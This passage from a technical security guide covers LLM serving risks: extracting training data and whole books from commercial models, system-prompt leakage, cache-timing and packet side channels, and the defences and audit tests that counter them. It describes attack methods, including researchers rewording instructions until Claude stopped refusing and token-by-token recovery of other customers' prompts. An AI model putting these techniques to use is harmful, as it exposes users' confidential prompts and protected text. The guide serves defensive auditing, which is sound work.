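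Another reply is that even the full reasoning is an imperfect guide, as O'Shei accepts. Some of the GPT-5 reasoning that the researchers decoded was barely legible. OpenAI's newer designs may also leave less reasoning to read. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique behind Astra's better performance also makes the model reveal less of its thinking.

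These replies only partly answer the objection, because an imperfect warning can still be useful. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider publishing the reasoning of older models, which would let many more people study it at less commercial risk. Customers can also log what an agent does and use ordinary code to block dangerous actions. These measures protect them even if the reasoning is misleading, but give less warning of what the agent is about to try.

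### Checklist for state that the client holds

The same precautions apply to any saved state that a server hands to a client and later trusts.

1. Decide whether the state needs to leave the server. If storage is affordable and the customer permits it, send a random reference number and check on each use that it belongs to the account.
2. Bind each block to the account, the conversation, the preceding messages and the models allowed to read it. Take the account from the login, never from a field that the client can edit.
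3. Generate a fresh, unpredictable number N for every block and make sure the server never reuses one with the same key.
4. Write down what happens when a customer branches or shortens a conversation or changes model. Have the server issue new blocks in these cases instead of relaxing the check.
5. Retire the keys that protected unbound blocks. Set an end date for accepting the old format, and renew archives only for their verified owners.
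6. Try to replay valid blocks in another conversation, in another account, with another model and after an edited message. The server should reject the block or drop the reasoning each time, while an ordinary continuation still works.
7. Test whether each model that can read a block will disclose it, starting with the weakest. Check answers and tool calls, and repeat every attack that once succeeded after each update.
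8. Treat the length of a block as public. Green recovered a secret from an application's instructions by having the model reason at length when a chosen bit was 1 and briefly when it was 0. Binding does not prevent this, so keep passwords and keys out of the model's instructions.
9. Tell customers to delete reasoning blocks before they share a session, and to replace any credentials that an agent handled in sessions they have already published.

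## Testing whether a service gives out its training data

A customer may also be able to make a model repeat text from its training data. For some training texts, the model gives each correct next token such a high probability that a suitable opening makes it write out the rest. Nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular email, so the model's owner can't list, restrict or delete such texts as they could records in a database. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, the trace of a text in the weights, from extraction, in which the model reproduces the text.

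The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the passage exactly in about 61% of attempts (0.99^50). At 0.9 per token the figure is about 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) classifies extraction by the attacker's goal and by how closely the output must match the training text. In targeted extraction, the attacker wants one particular text, such as the phone number that follows a name in an email. In untargeted extraction, the attacker accepts any protected passage. Verbatim extraction requires every token to match, while approximate extraction allows a set number of differences, such as five changed tokens in 50. Untargeted attacks are easier because there are more ways to succeed.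 If each of a million passages has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in a reply, the chance that at least one appears can be as high as one in a thousand.

### Why one completion understates the risk

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. Testers normally use greedy decoding (temperature 0) and get one yes or no for each passage, but customers usually receive sampled replies and can ask again.

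*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of training text that the greedy test misses. The open model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row but second for the 37th, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and diverged from the original. When the model sampled from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of writing all 50 tokens correctly.

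They therefore call a passage extractable if it appears at least once in n samples with probability p or more. If one sample reproduces the passage with probability p_z, the repeated-trial formula gives

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z)

For the passage above, a 95% chance of success takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.838, or 17 samples. A passage with p_z = 0.001 takes 2,995. The provider can find p_z without drawing these samples by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens.

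Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 training emails from Pythia 2.8B, while enough sampling would extract 9.04%. For the 12B model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It made Pythia 1B look riskier than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of queries.

Testing only for exact matches also misses some of the risk. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that LLaMA 13B completes exactly 14.3% of the time. The model produces two slightly altered versions 14.8% and 6.7% of the time, so at least 35.8% of attempts produce a recognisable copy. For some passages, the risk rose from zero to over 85% once the researchers allowed small differences.

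A training passage has too many near copies for a tester to add up their probabilities one by one, and estimating the total by sampling is slow. If the model produces a near copy 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Estimating a 0.1% risk reliably takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead search the most likely continuations, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the risk with about as much computation as 20 samples.

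### Telling memory from prediction

A model can write a training sentence without having memorised it, because the sentence is predictable or the prompt gives it away. To rule this out, the tester needs a control, which is similar text that the model has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff:

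| Length the model had to reproduce | Training passages reproduced | False-positive level from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent extraction at 10 tokens would also occur on text the model never saw, but this share falls to almost zero at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Even the 0.04% is too high, because the one match behind it was text the model had seen in training.

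An attacker may be unable to extract text that a model has memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book exactly, with 95% probability, within 100,000 queries per passage. Extracting the passages that only just counted as memorised would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. A provider testing for leaks needs the 12.3% figure, though the 68.5% figure may matter more in a dispute over whether the weights contain a copy of the book.

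### From a repeated word to whole books

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that asking ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, to repeat one word forever could make it drop its chat style and produce ordinary web text. They compared this output with nine terabytes of public web data and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They had found no accidental overlap of more than 25 tokens between new news articles and an older dataset, and doubled that figure to set the minimum. They recovered over 10,000 training examples with $200 of queries. The model gave out training data 150 times as often as it did under earlier attacks, which had made it seem to give out almost none.

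Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted whole books from commercial models. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), they tested four models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue the text exactly, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first sent many randomly misspelled and reordered versions of the instruction until one got past the model's refusals.

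They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, in the book's order. The best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of book recovered | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
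| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models could continue it. The long matches are therefore strong evidence of memorisation. They don't show which model memorised most, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each. Most of the other experiments, on thirteen books in total, recovered 10% or less. All four models have successors, which may behave differently.

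*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, who also worked on the book experiments above, disputes this figure because it counts matches of only five words, which the model could have assembled from the detailed plot summaries in the prompts. The study also has no control using books the models had not been trained on. For 24 of its 243 pairs of book and model, it reports 20–51% coverage although no single reply matched its passage for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as real extraction. Fine-tuning can thus bring out text that the original model withholds, so providers that sell fine-tuning should test the fine-tuned models too.

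### How many queries an attacker needs

Liu, Evans and Xiong propose a measure of this risk for a whole set of protected texts. Their attacker can send prompts and may be able to set the temperature and see the probabilities of the top tokens, but can't see the weights. To find the worst case, they assume the attacker knows all the text before the protected passage and chooses the best settings for every token.

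They call a service (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries, on average, to obtain any protected passage of l tokens. If p* is the highest probability that one query returns such a passage, then

b = −log₂ p*

A p* of 1/1,024 gives b = 10. If greedy decoding reproduces even one passage, b = 0 for the whole set, so a provider should also record how many passages fall below each level.

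Decoding settings can make a model more or less likely to reproduce its training data. Suppose at one step the model gives the correct token a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of the correct token to 69%, and at temperature 0 the model always picks it. If the correct token is the one with 40%, the same changes lower its chance to 31% and then to zero.

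Top-k, which limits the number of candidate tokens, has a similar effect. With k = 40, the model can't write a passage in which one correct token ranks 41st. But if that token ranks third, an attacker who sets k to 3 and raises the temperature can bring its probability close to 1/3. A token of rank r can't have a probability above 1/r under any of these settings. If one token in a 50-token passage ranks second, another ranks third and the rest rank first, the passage therefore has a probability of at most 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and b is about 2.6.

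No real attacker knows these ranks in advance, so the measure is an upper limit on the risk. The researchers tested it on GPT-2 and an 8-billion-weight Llama model, not on commercial services. The measure also rated some texts outside the training data as easy to extract, so testing whether a model has memorised something still requires a control.

### Why a privacy guarantee doesn't settle the matter

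Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change the finished model. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ make it harder to tell whether a record was in the training set. Developers do this by limiting each record's influence during training and adding random noise.

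Extraction depends on how likely the text is to appear, whereas this guarantee limits how much more likely one record makes it. Liu, Evans and Xiong use a known bound on the chance p₁ of recovering a record, where p₀ is the chance of guessing it without the model:

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

With ε = 1 and δ ignored, the bound for a random password with p₀ = 10⁻⁹ is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is excellent protection. For a famous sentence with p₀ = 0.4, the bound is 64%. Protection is similarly weak when a passage appears in many records, because removing one copy leaves the others in the training set.

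The effect of training on a record can be easy to detect even when the record is hard to extract. If training raises the record's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, an observer could easily detect the change, but extracting the text would still take about a million queries. Membership inference, in which a tester tries to guess whether a record was in the training set, is therefore a poor substitute for an extraction test.

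### What each defence stops and what it costs

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Memorisation caused by repeated copies | Rare texts, and copies that differ too much to detect | Processing the whole dataset before training |
| Differential privacy | Memorisation of a secret that occurs in one record | Text that many records share | Slower training and usually a less accurate model |
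| Output filter | Copies of the texts on its list | Altered copies and unlisted texts | A check on every reply, and blocked quotations |
| Refusal training | Direct requests for protected text | Text obtained by jailbreaks, retries or fine-tuning | Refusals of honest requests, such as for public-domain books |

The evidence that deduplicating training data makes it harder to extract is mixed. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers repeated more often in the training data were easier to extract. But when Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 6.9B, memorised text made up 0.596% of the output of the version trained on deduplicated data and 0.548% of the output of the other version. Removing duplicate documents may leave the same passage in many different documents. Liu, Evans and Xiong suggest that careless deduplication could raise the worst-case risk by making the remaining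 texts more distinctive, though they did not test this directly.

In one set of experiments, differential privacy reduced extraction from GPT-2, but tightening ε helped only a little more. Training a Llama model to follow instructions and then to avoid verbatim copying had a larger effect, cutting the share of a book collection that could be extracted within 2^32 queries from 20% to 0.4%. Restricting the token probabilities that the API returns lowered it to 0.03%. However, the attack on ChatGPT showed that chat training can hide memorised text without removing it.

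Filters and refusals also failed in the book experiments. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text at first returned empty replies, but Ahmed and colleagues largely avoided it by changing the request and the settings. Claude stopped refusing when they asked for shorter replies. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later answered the same one.

### A test for providers

1. Plant test strings, known as canaries, before training. For example, a made-up person's locker code could be nine random digits. Plant some strings once and others 10 or 100 times, and keep similar unplanted strings as controls. A provider that builds on someone else's model can do this only in its own fine-tuning data.
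2. Select real passages that would do harm if they leaked, and match them with unseen text of the same kind and length. Check the controls for old quotations. The control book that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used for *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen.
3. Calculate p_z for every passage at the production settings and at any others that customers can choose. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing toolkit, includes this kind of test.
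4. Fix the matching rule in advance. For prose, require at least 50 tokens and allow a few differences. For a phone number or key, require the complete value. Don't count text that the prompt supplied.
5. Set the threshold for memorisation from the controls. With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, a passage must score above the tenth-highest control.
6. Set a separate limit for release. If an attacker can send 100,000 queries and the provider accepts a 1% chance of a leak, p_z must stay below about 10⁻⁷. Base the number of queries on all the accounts an attacker could open, since copying campaigns have used thousands.
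7. Sample the finished service with its system prompt, filters and refusals in place. Try different openings, repeated requests and long continuations. If 3,000 samples contain no match, the provider can rule out a risk above about 0.1% for that prompt, but not a smaller one.
8. Repeat the test for each model version on offer. More (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, found that combining prompts, model sizes and training checkpoints could double the amount extracted, even with deduplicated data.

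### Confidential system instructions

A system prompt is easier to extract than training data because it is part of the model's input. A customer can ask the model to repeat, summarise or translate its instructions. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned model to repeat text from its prompt, it copied unseen text as readily as training text. Training the model to refuse such requests helps but, as with prompt injection, does not guarantee protection.

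A developer can detect some leaks of a system prompt by putting a unique marker in it and searching replies for that marker, but a translation or paraphrase of the prompt may omit the marker. It is safer to assume that customers will eventually read the prompt, and to keep secrets out of it. The prompt can leak even if the model never repeats it, because a server's cache may return replies faster when a stranger correctly guesses the prompt's text.

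## Stopping response times and traffic from revealing prompts

When customers share a prefix cache, a reply starts sooner if the request opens with text that another customer recently sent, so an attacker can check guesses about other customers' prompts by timing the replies. This timing difference is a side channel, an unintended signal that can be used to infer secret data. An eavesdropper on a customer's network connection can use the size and timing of encrypted packets as another side channel, because both depend on the text inside the packets.

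### How a fast reply confirms a guess

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports how caching affected response times for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on an A100, a data-centre GPU. When the first 2,119 tokens of a prompt were not in the cache, the first token of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds (ms). When they were cached, it took 32.8 ms. An attacker who has measured both cases can send the opening of a prompt, time the reply, and learn whether someone recently sent the same text. These times come from the server's counters, so a remote attacker would also have to allow for network delays.

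The gap between hits and misses grows with the length of the match. Song and colleagues estimate that a model of this size needs about 0.045 ms to process one prompt token and less than a hundredth of that to load a stored result, so a match of 2,000 tokens saves about 90 ms, while a single token makes almost no visible difference. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas and Guarnieri (2026) found that the gap is wider for larger models and that a busy server hides it, because time in the queue outweighs the time saved. With a model of half a billion weights, they could hardly tell hits from misses.

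Prompts built from a template are the easiest targets. Addagada gives the example of a banking assistant that sends "Show transactions for account [number] in [month]". The serving software vLLM stores results in blocks of 16 tokens, so guessing a wholly unknown block would mean trying about 10^83 combinations. But an eight-digit account number has only 10^8 possible values, and an attacker can use a single request to check whether the bank recently handled a particular account.

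The time a correct guess saves also depends on where the secret is in the prompt. If a long stretch of known text follows the account number, a correct guess also matches all of that text and saves a lot of time. If the number comes last, a correct guess may match only one more block. Song and colleagues estimate that this saves about 0.7 ms, and an attacker could seldom detect so small a difference from one request.

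An attacker can't simply repeat a guess, because the first attempt caches it and the second then hits the attacker's own entry. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026) therefore allows one attempt per candidate. In its test on vLLM, a mock attacker had five candidates for a company's 619-token system prompt. The reply to the correct one started after 76 ms, and the replies to the other four started after 133 to 136 ms. The test used a lightly loaded server and a list that included the correct prompt. A real attacker would have to build the list from leaked documents, job advertisements or the behaviour of the public product.

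Semantic caches leak more because a hit skips computing the reply altogether. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured timing gaps of about 70 to 450 ms on such a cache. Their attacker identified which of ten medical topics another user had asked about in 96% to 99% of trials, compared with 10% for random guessing.

### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

Because the cache matches text from the beginning, an attacker can recover an unknown prompt one token at a time. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a prompt of n tokens has V^n possible versions, but confirming each token separately takes at most n × V guesses. In practice it takes far fewer, because the attacker uses a language model to propose the most likely next tokens.

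Song and colleagues tried this by timing replies from a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model on a local network. Using a single timing per guess, they recognised 88% of hits on the tenth token of a prompt but mistook 10% of misses for hits. They then took ten timings per guess and counted a hit only if more than five indicated one. This raised the share of hits recognised to 99% and lowered the share of misses mistaken for hits to 0.3%. If the errors had been independent, that second share would have fallen to about 0.015%, so some of the noise must have persisted from one timing to the next.

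To repeat a timing measurement, the researchers cleared the cache with 15 unrelated requests and then used the victim's chatbot, which loaded its system prompt again. Each recovered token took about 5.6 guesses and 111 queries on average. Even on the half of the 200 prompts where the attack worked best, it recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens, so it usually revealed only the opening of the prompt.

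In an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wu and colleagues used the order of replies instead of their timing, because SGLang serves requests with longer cached matches first. The attacker sends identical filler requests, then requests testing the candidate tokens, then more filler. The filler ends in an unlikely token, and once the server has processed the first few filler requests, the rest match the cache by one token more than a wrong candidate does. The server then answers the wrong candidates last, while the correct one keeps its place between the two groups of filler.

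They ran this against a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model on one A100:

| What the attacker knew | What the attacker wanted | Prompts recovered fully or partly | Candidate requests per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole prompt | 95% | 126–212 |
| The template | The user's details | 99% | 50–132 |
| The user's input and the reply | The template | 98% | 18–59 |

In one case, 60 candidate requests revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten candidates to recover, but some rare tokens took thousands.

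These results somewhat overstate how well the attack works. The success rates include partial recoveries, and an attacker with no prior knowledge fully recovered only 56 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts. The request counts also exclude filler requests. Each volley needed more than 16 of these on either side of the candidates because the server processed up to 16 requests at once. Finally, everything ran on one machine, whereas in a large service the attacker's requests might go to a server that doesn't hold the victim's text.

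Pennas and Guarnieri's attack, published in March 2026, again used timing. The attacker knew the public text of a prompt but not one secret in the middle, and tried 20 values for it on vLLM. Only the ninth value, the correct one, made the whole prompt hit the cache, and the time to first token clearly dropped. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate.

Yan and Zhang report that an attacker timing replies to find one hidden token among 467 candidates succeeded 92.4% of the time with a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, 33.4% with an 8-billion-weight Llama and 6.2% with a 1.8-billion-weight Qwen. The attack on reply order, with up to 10,000 candidates, succeeded 68.8%, 81.8% and 67.6% of the time on the same models. A small, fast model therefore protects much better against timing than against reordering.

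All these servers were in laboratories. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a practical way to extract prompts token by token in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, but they could not reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. The more realistic threat to a commercial service is that an attacker confirms a long guess or a field in a known template.

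### Which commercial services shared their caches

Gu and colleagues audited 17 commercial APIs in September and October 2024. They detected prompt caching at eight, and seven of these shared cached text between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI the sharing affected a model that turns text into numerical representations for search. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared the cache only within one organisation, as the documentation stated.

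After Gu and colleagues reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its search model before the audit was published. The audit also showed that OpenAI had built this model like a chat model, which the company had not disclosed. The cache hits showed that the model reused the start of a text even when the ending differed, which is possible only if its processing of each token depends on earlier tokens alone, as in a chat model.

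In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated this kind of test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Fahey found no sharing between accounts when customers called these providers directly. But sharing reappeared when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers under its own credentials, so each provider treated all of OpenRouter's users as one customer.

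At Groq, every request from the second OpenRouter account used text that the first had cached. At Fireworks, the first token took 386 ms on average when prompts shared an opening and 428 ms when they did not. At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests used text cached by the other account. The sharing stopped when users gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey heard nothing more after granting access.

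The attacker didn't need to time responses from Groq or OpenAI, because the responses include the number of prompt tokens that came from the cache. An attacker can also work this out from the bill, since OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input on its GPT-5 models.

As of 2026, the large providers that Fahey tested appear to keep their direct customers' cached text separate, but intermediaries can undo that separation. A company that runs its own serving software has to set up the separation itself. According to *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, in April 2026 the default settings of vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and TensorRT-LLM still matched cached text without checking who had sent it.

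### Separating customers without losing the cache

The surest defence is to make one customer's entries unreachable by another. vLLM finds a cached block by its hash, which depends on the block and everything before it:

h_0 = H(block 0)

h_j = H(h_(j−1), block j)

The provider derives a secret value σ, called a salt, from the customer's identity and a key that only the server holds. It then computes the first hash as H(σ ∥ block 0). Every later hash depends on the first, so two customers who send identical text get different hashes, and an attacker's guesses always miss the victim's entries. Salting doesn't help with a semantic cache, which matches by similarity, so the provider must give each customer a separate index.

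A developer who can't change the serving software can get the same effect by putting a different random string at the start of each user's prompt. The string has to stay secret, because an attacker who knew it could put it in front of a guessed prompt.

Yan and Zhang compared separate caches with two less drastic defences, one of which is their own:

| Defence | Highest success rate of three attacks on three models | Cost in speed |
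|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 92.4% | None |
| Separate cache for each customer | 1.0% | First token 44–46% later with the 14-billion-weight model |
| SafeKV: sharing only text that a classifier considers harmless | 2.0% | None for public text; no sharing of sensitive text |
| Mirage: sharing everything but delaying replies to suspicious guesses | 0.4% | Up to 1.5% for public text; about 150 ms rises to 418 ms for text under attack |

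A heavily loaded server also handled about 1.6 times as many requests with Mirage as with separate caches, because it didn't have to process the same openings again for each customer. How much separate caches reduce performance depends heavily on how much text customers have in common. Pennas and Guarnieri cite real workloads in which 9% to 60% of requests from the same user share an opening, compared with at most 30% across users. A service whose customers write their own prompts would lose little by separating their caches, since most reuse comes from one person continuing a conversation.

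When customers share a long public opening, Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the private text begins. For a 2,000-token public opening and 119 private tokens, the estimated time to first token is 41.2 ms, which keeps about 93% of the saving from full sharing. Addagada calculated this estimate from the earlier measurements and has not tested the method on a server. The provider must place the boundary correctly, because any secret before it stays exposed.

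Selective sharing lets the provider keep more of the cache, but each version can still leak secrets. SafeKV fails whenever its classifier mistakes a secret for harmless text. Pennas and Guarnieri's own defence, CacheSolidarity, ignores the content and records who created each block. When a second customer reuses a block, the system marks it and stops other customers from reusing the creator's cached text beyond that point. In their tests this was 5% to 10% slower than full sharing and up to 30% faster than separate caches. But a block has no mark until someone else has used it, so an attacker whose first guess is correct still sees a hit, which happens half the time if the secret is a yes-or-no answer.

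Mirage also leaves the first guess undelayed. It counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening. From the second continuation on, it delays every reply to roughly the time of a slow cache miss. It delays the whole stream by the same amount, because holding back only the first token would release the following ones in a burst that reveals a cache hit. It also shuffles the order of replies to requests sent together, which removes the signal that Wu and colleagues used.

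However, Mirage keeps a separate count for each signed-in account. One proxy network that Anthropic described had 20,000 accounts, and an attacker with that many would apparently get 20,000 undelayed guesses. Mirage also doesn't conceal the number of cached tokens, so a provider that relies on delay must also remove that number from replies and keep discounts from revealing it.

Adding a random delay is weaker still. A uniformly random delay between 0 and 200 ms has a standard deviation of about 58 ms, which is larger than many of the gaps described above. But an attacker who can average 25 timings reduces that noise to under 12 ms, and honest customers wait an extra 100 ms on average.

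Separate caches are the best default for confidential prompts. Providers can still share openings they know are public, such as their own standard instructions. A gateway should pass on an identifier for each of its users, and the provider should include it in the salt. OpenAI's existing cache-key setting is not a substitute, because it only influences which server handles a request, and users with different keys can still reach the same server.

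### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on the network needs neither an account with the provider nor a shared cache. Encryption hides the contents of a packet but hardly changes its length. If each packet of a streamed reply carries one token and 100 bytes of fixed overhead, the tokens "You", " can" and " move" produce packets of 103, 104 and 105 bytes. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that used such lengths to recover parts of encrypted replies.

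The gaps between packets carry information too, especially with speculative decoding. In this technique, a small, fast method drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The server keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the large model rejects, and adds one token of the large model's own. If the method drafts four tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, one pass produces on average

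1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ tokens

Predictable text with a = 0.9 yields about 4.1 tokens per pass, so a 100-token reply takes about 24 passes. Unusual text with a = 0.5 yields about 1.9 tokens per pass, so a reply of the same length takes about 52. An eavesdropper can therefore use the timing and sizes of the packets to tell how predictable each part of the reply is.

Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects three papers on attacks that exploit response times and traffic. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish specific messages or infer the user's language. An attacker who interfered instead of only listening could also recover phone and credit card numbers from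 messages, but only on the open-source systems.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* measured how often an eavesdropper could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time:

| Speculative decoding scheme | Correct at temperature 0.3 | Correct at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |

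Making the output more random makes the pattern less repeatable, but this hardly helped with REST. Choosing from 50 known prompts is much easier than working out an unknown one. Some schemes use confidential text as a source of drafts, and the researchers also recovered this text at over 25 tokens per second.

Whisper Leak, from 2025, covers the most commercial models. It classifies the topic of a conversation from packet sizes and timing. On 28 models from major providers, it often achieved an area under the precision–recall curve above 98%. This measure averages the share of alarms that are correct over all detection thresholds. For many of the models, the attack found 5% to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, with no false alarms when unrelated conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to 1.

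That last result is demanding. To find 10% of the target conversations and still be right in 90% of its alarms, a classifier could wrongly flag only about one unrelated conversation in 900,000:

0.1 / (0.1 + 10,000 × f) = 0.9, so f ≈ 0.0000011

Confirming a rate this low at 95% confidence would take about 2.7 million unrelated conversations without a false alarm, so any figure for this ratio must come from a very large test or be extrapolated from a smaller one. Still, an internet provider or government that monitors many people doesn't need to catch every conversation, because even a few reliable detections could put someone at risk.

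### Why padding and grouping help only partly

The Whisper Leak researchers tested three defences. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. Providers they contacted have introduced initial countermeasures.

Random padding adds a varying number of meaningless bytes to each packet. This hides the length of any one token, but an observer can still estimate the average over a long reply. Suppose replies on two topics differ by half a byte per token on average, and the server adds between 0 and 31 bytes to each packet. Over 200 tokens, the totals differ by 100 bytes, while the padding varies randomly by about 130 bytes. Over 1,000 tokens, the difference grows to 500 bytes, but the variation grows only to about 290. Padding also leaves the timing of packets unchanged.

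Grouping sends several tokens in one packet, so the eavesdropper sees their combined length and fewer gaps. With groups of five, a 100-token reply still produces 20 packet sizes and 19 gaps, and the gaps are still shorter when the model generates text quickly. Larger groups hide more but make the reply appear in bursts. Inserting packets that carry no text disguises the number of real packets and the gaps between them. But the real packets are still in the stream, and a classifier trained on traffic with the same kind of insertions can learn to allow for the insertions.

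Sending fixed-size packets at a fixed rate would remove both signals, but the server would have to send every reply at a speed it can always maintain. The reply's length would still be visible unless the server padded that too. A customer with especially sensitive traffic can turn streaming off and receive the whole reply at once. This hides the individual tokens and their timing, but the customer waits longer, and an eavesdropper can still see the total size and time.

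### A two-account test for shared caches

A provider can act as both victim and attacker to test whether its service shares cached text between customers. The procedure below follows the two audits of commercial APIs.

1. Open two accounts in different organisations. If resellers or gateways offer the model, open two accounts there as well.
2. Generate a prompt of about 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so that nobody else can have sent it. Send it from the first account.
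3. From the second account, send a prompt that has the same first 95% and a different ending. Limit the reply to one token and record how long it takes. This is the probe.
4. From the second account, also time an entirely new random prompt of the same length. This is the control. The lengths must match, because a short prompt that misses the cache can be faster than a long one that hits it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new letters each time, since every probe enters the cache. Mix probes and controls in random order so that changes in load affect both equally.
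6. Compare the two sets of times with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic D is the largest difference, at any cut-off time, between the share of probes and the share of controls that were faster.

With n timings in each set, the probability of getting a difference of at least D by luck, in the direction of faster probes, is approximately

p ≈ exp(−n × D²)

Both audits required p to be below 10⁻⁸, because timings are noisy and a false accusation against a provider would be serious. The number of timings needed is then n = 18.4 / D²:

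| D | Timings needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74 |
| 0.3 | 205 |
| 0.2 | 461 |
| 0.1 | 1,843 |

If 80% of probes but 50% of controls arrive within 300 ms, D is 0.3. The table gives 205 timings for this value, but the measured D varies from run to run. With 250 timings in each set, the number both audits used, the test would detect this difference only about 75% of the time. With 400, it would detect it more than 99% of the time. Each round uses three prompts of 5,000 tokens, so 400 rounds use 6 million tokens. At the prices Gu and colleagues paid, $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens, that costs $0.30 to $1.50.

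A negative result means little unless the test can detect caching that exists. The provider should first run the test with the same account sending both the original prompt and the probe. In Fahey's tests, timing failed to reveal OpenAI's cache even within a single account, although the reported count of cached tokens showed that the cache was working. If this check fails, the provider should take more timings, use longer prompts or test when the server is quiet. It should also have the first account send each prompt up to 25 times, because a service with many servers may otherwise route the probe to one that has not processed the text. Gu and colleagues needed 25 repetitions to detect sharing at OpenAI and Azure, but for most of the other services they needed only one.

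The provider should also read the cached-token counts in the second account's replies and send several probes at once to see whether their order changes. It should repeat the test whenever it updates the serving software or adds a gateway, since either can reconnect caches that were separate.

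## Sharing one accelerator between customers

Customers with separate prefix caches may still share a chip. A customer of a text API can do little to exploit this, because the provider's program runs every prompt. Attacks on the chip itself generally require running programs on it. Anyone can do that by renting part of a GPU, and an intruder can do it from an ordinary user account on a serving machine. The risk is therefore greatest for a provider that serves its model from a rented fraction of a GPU, or that runs customers' code on the GPUs that hold its weights.

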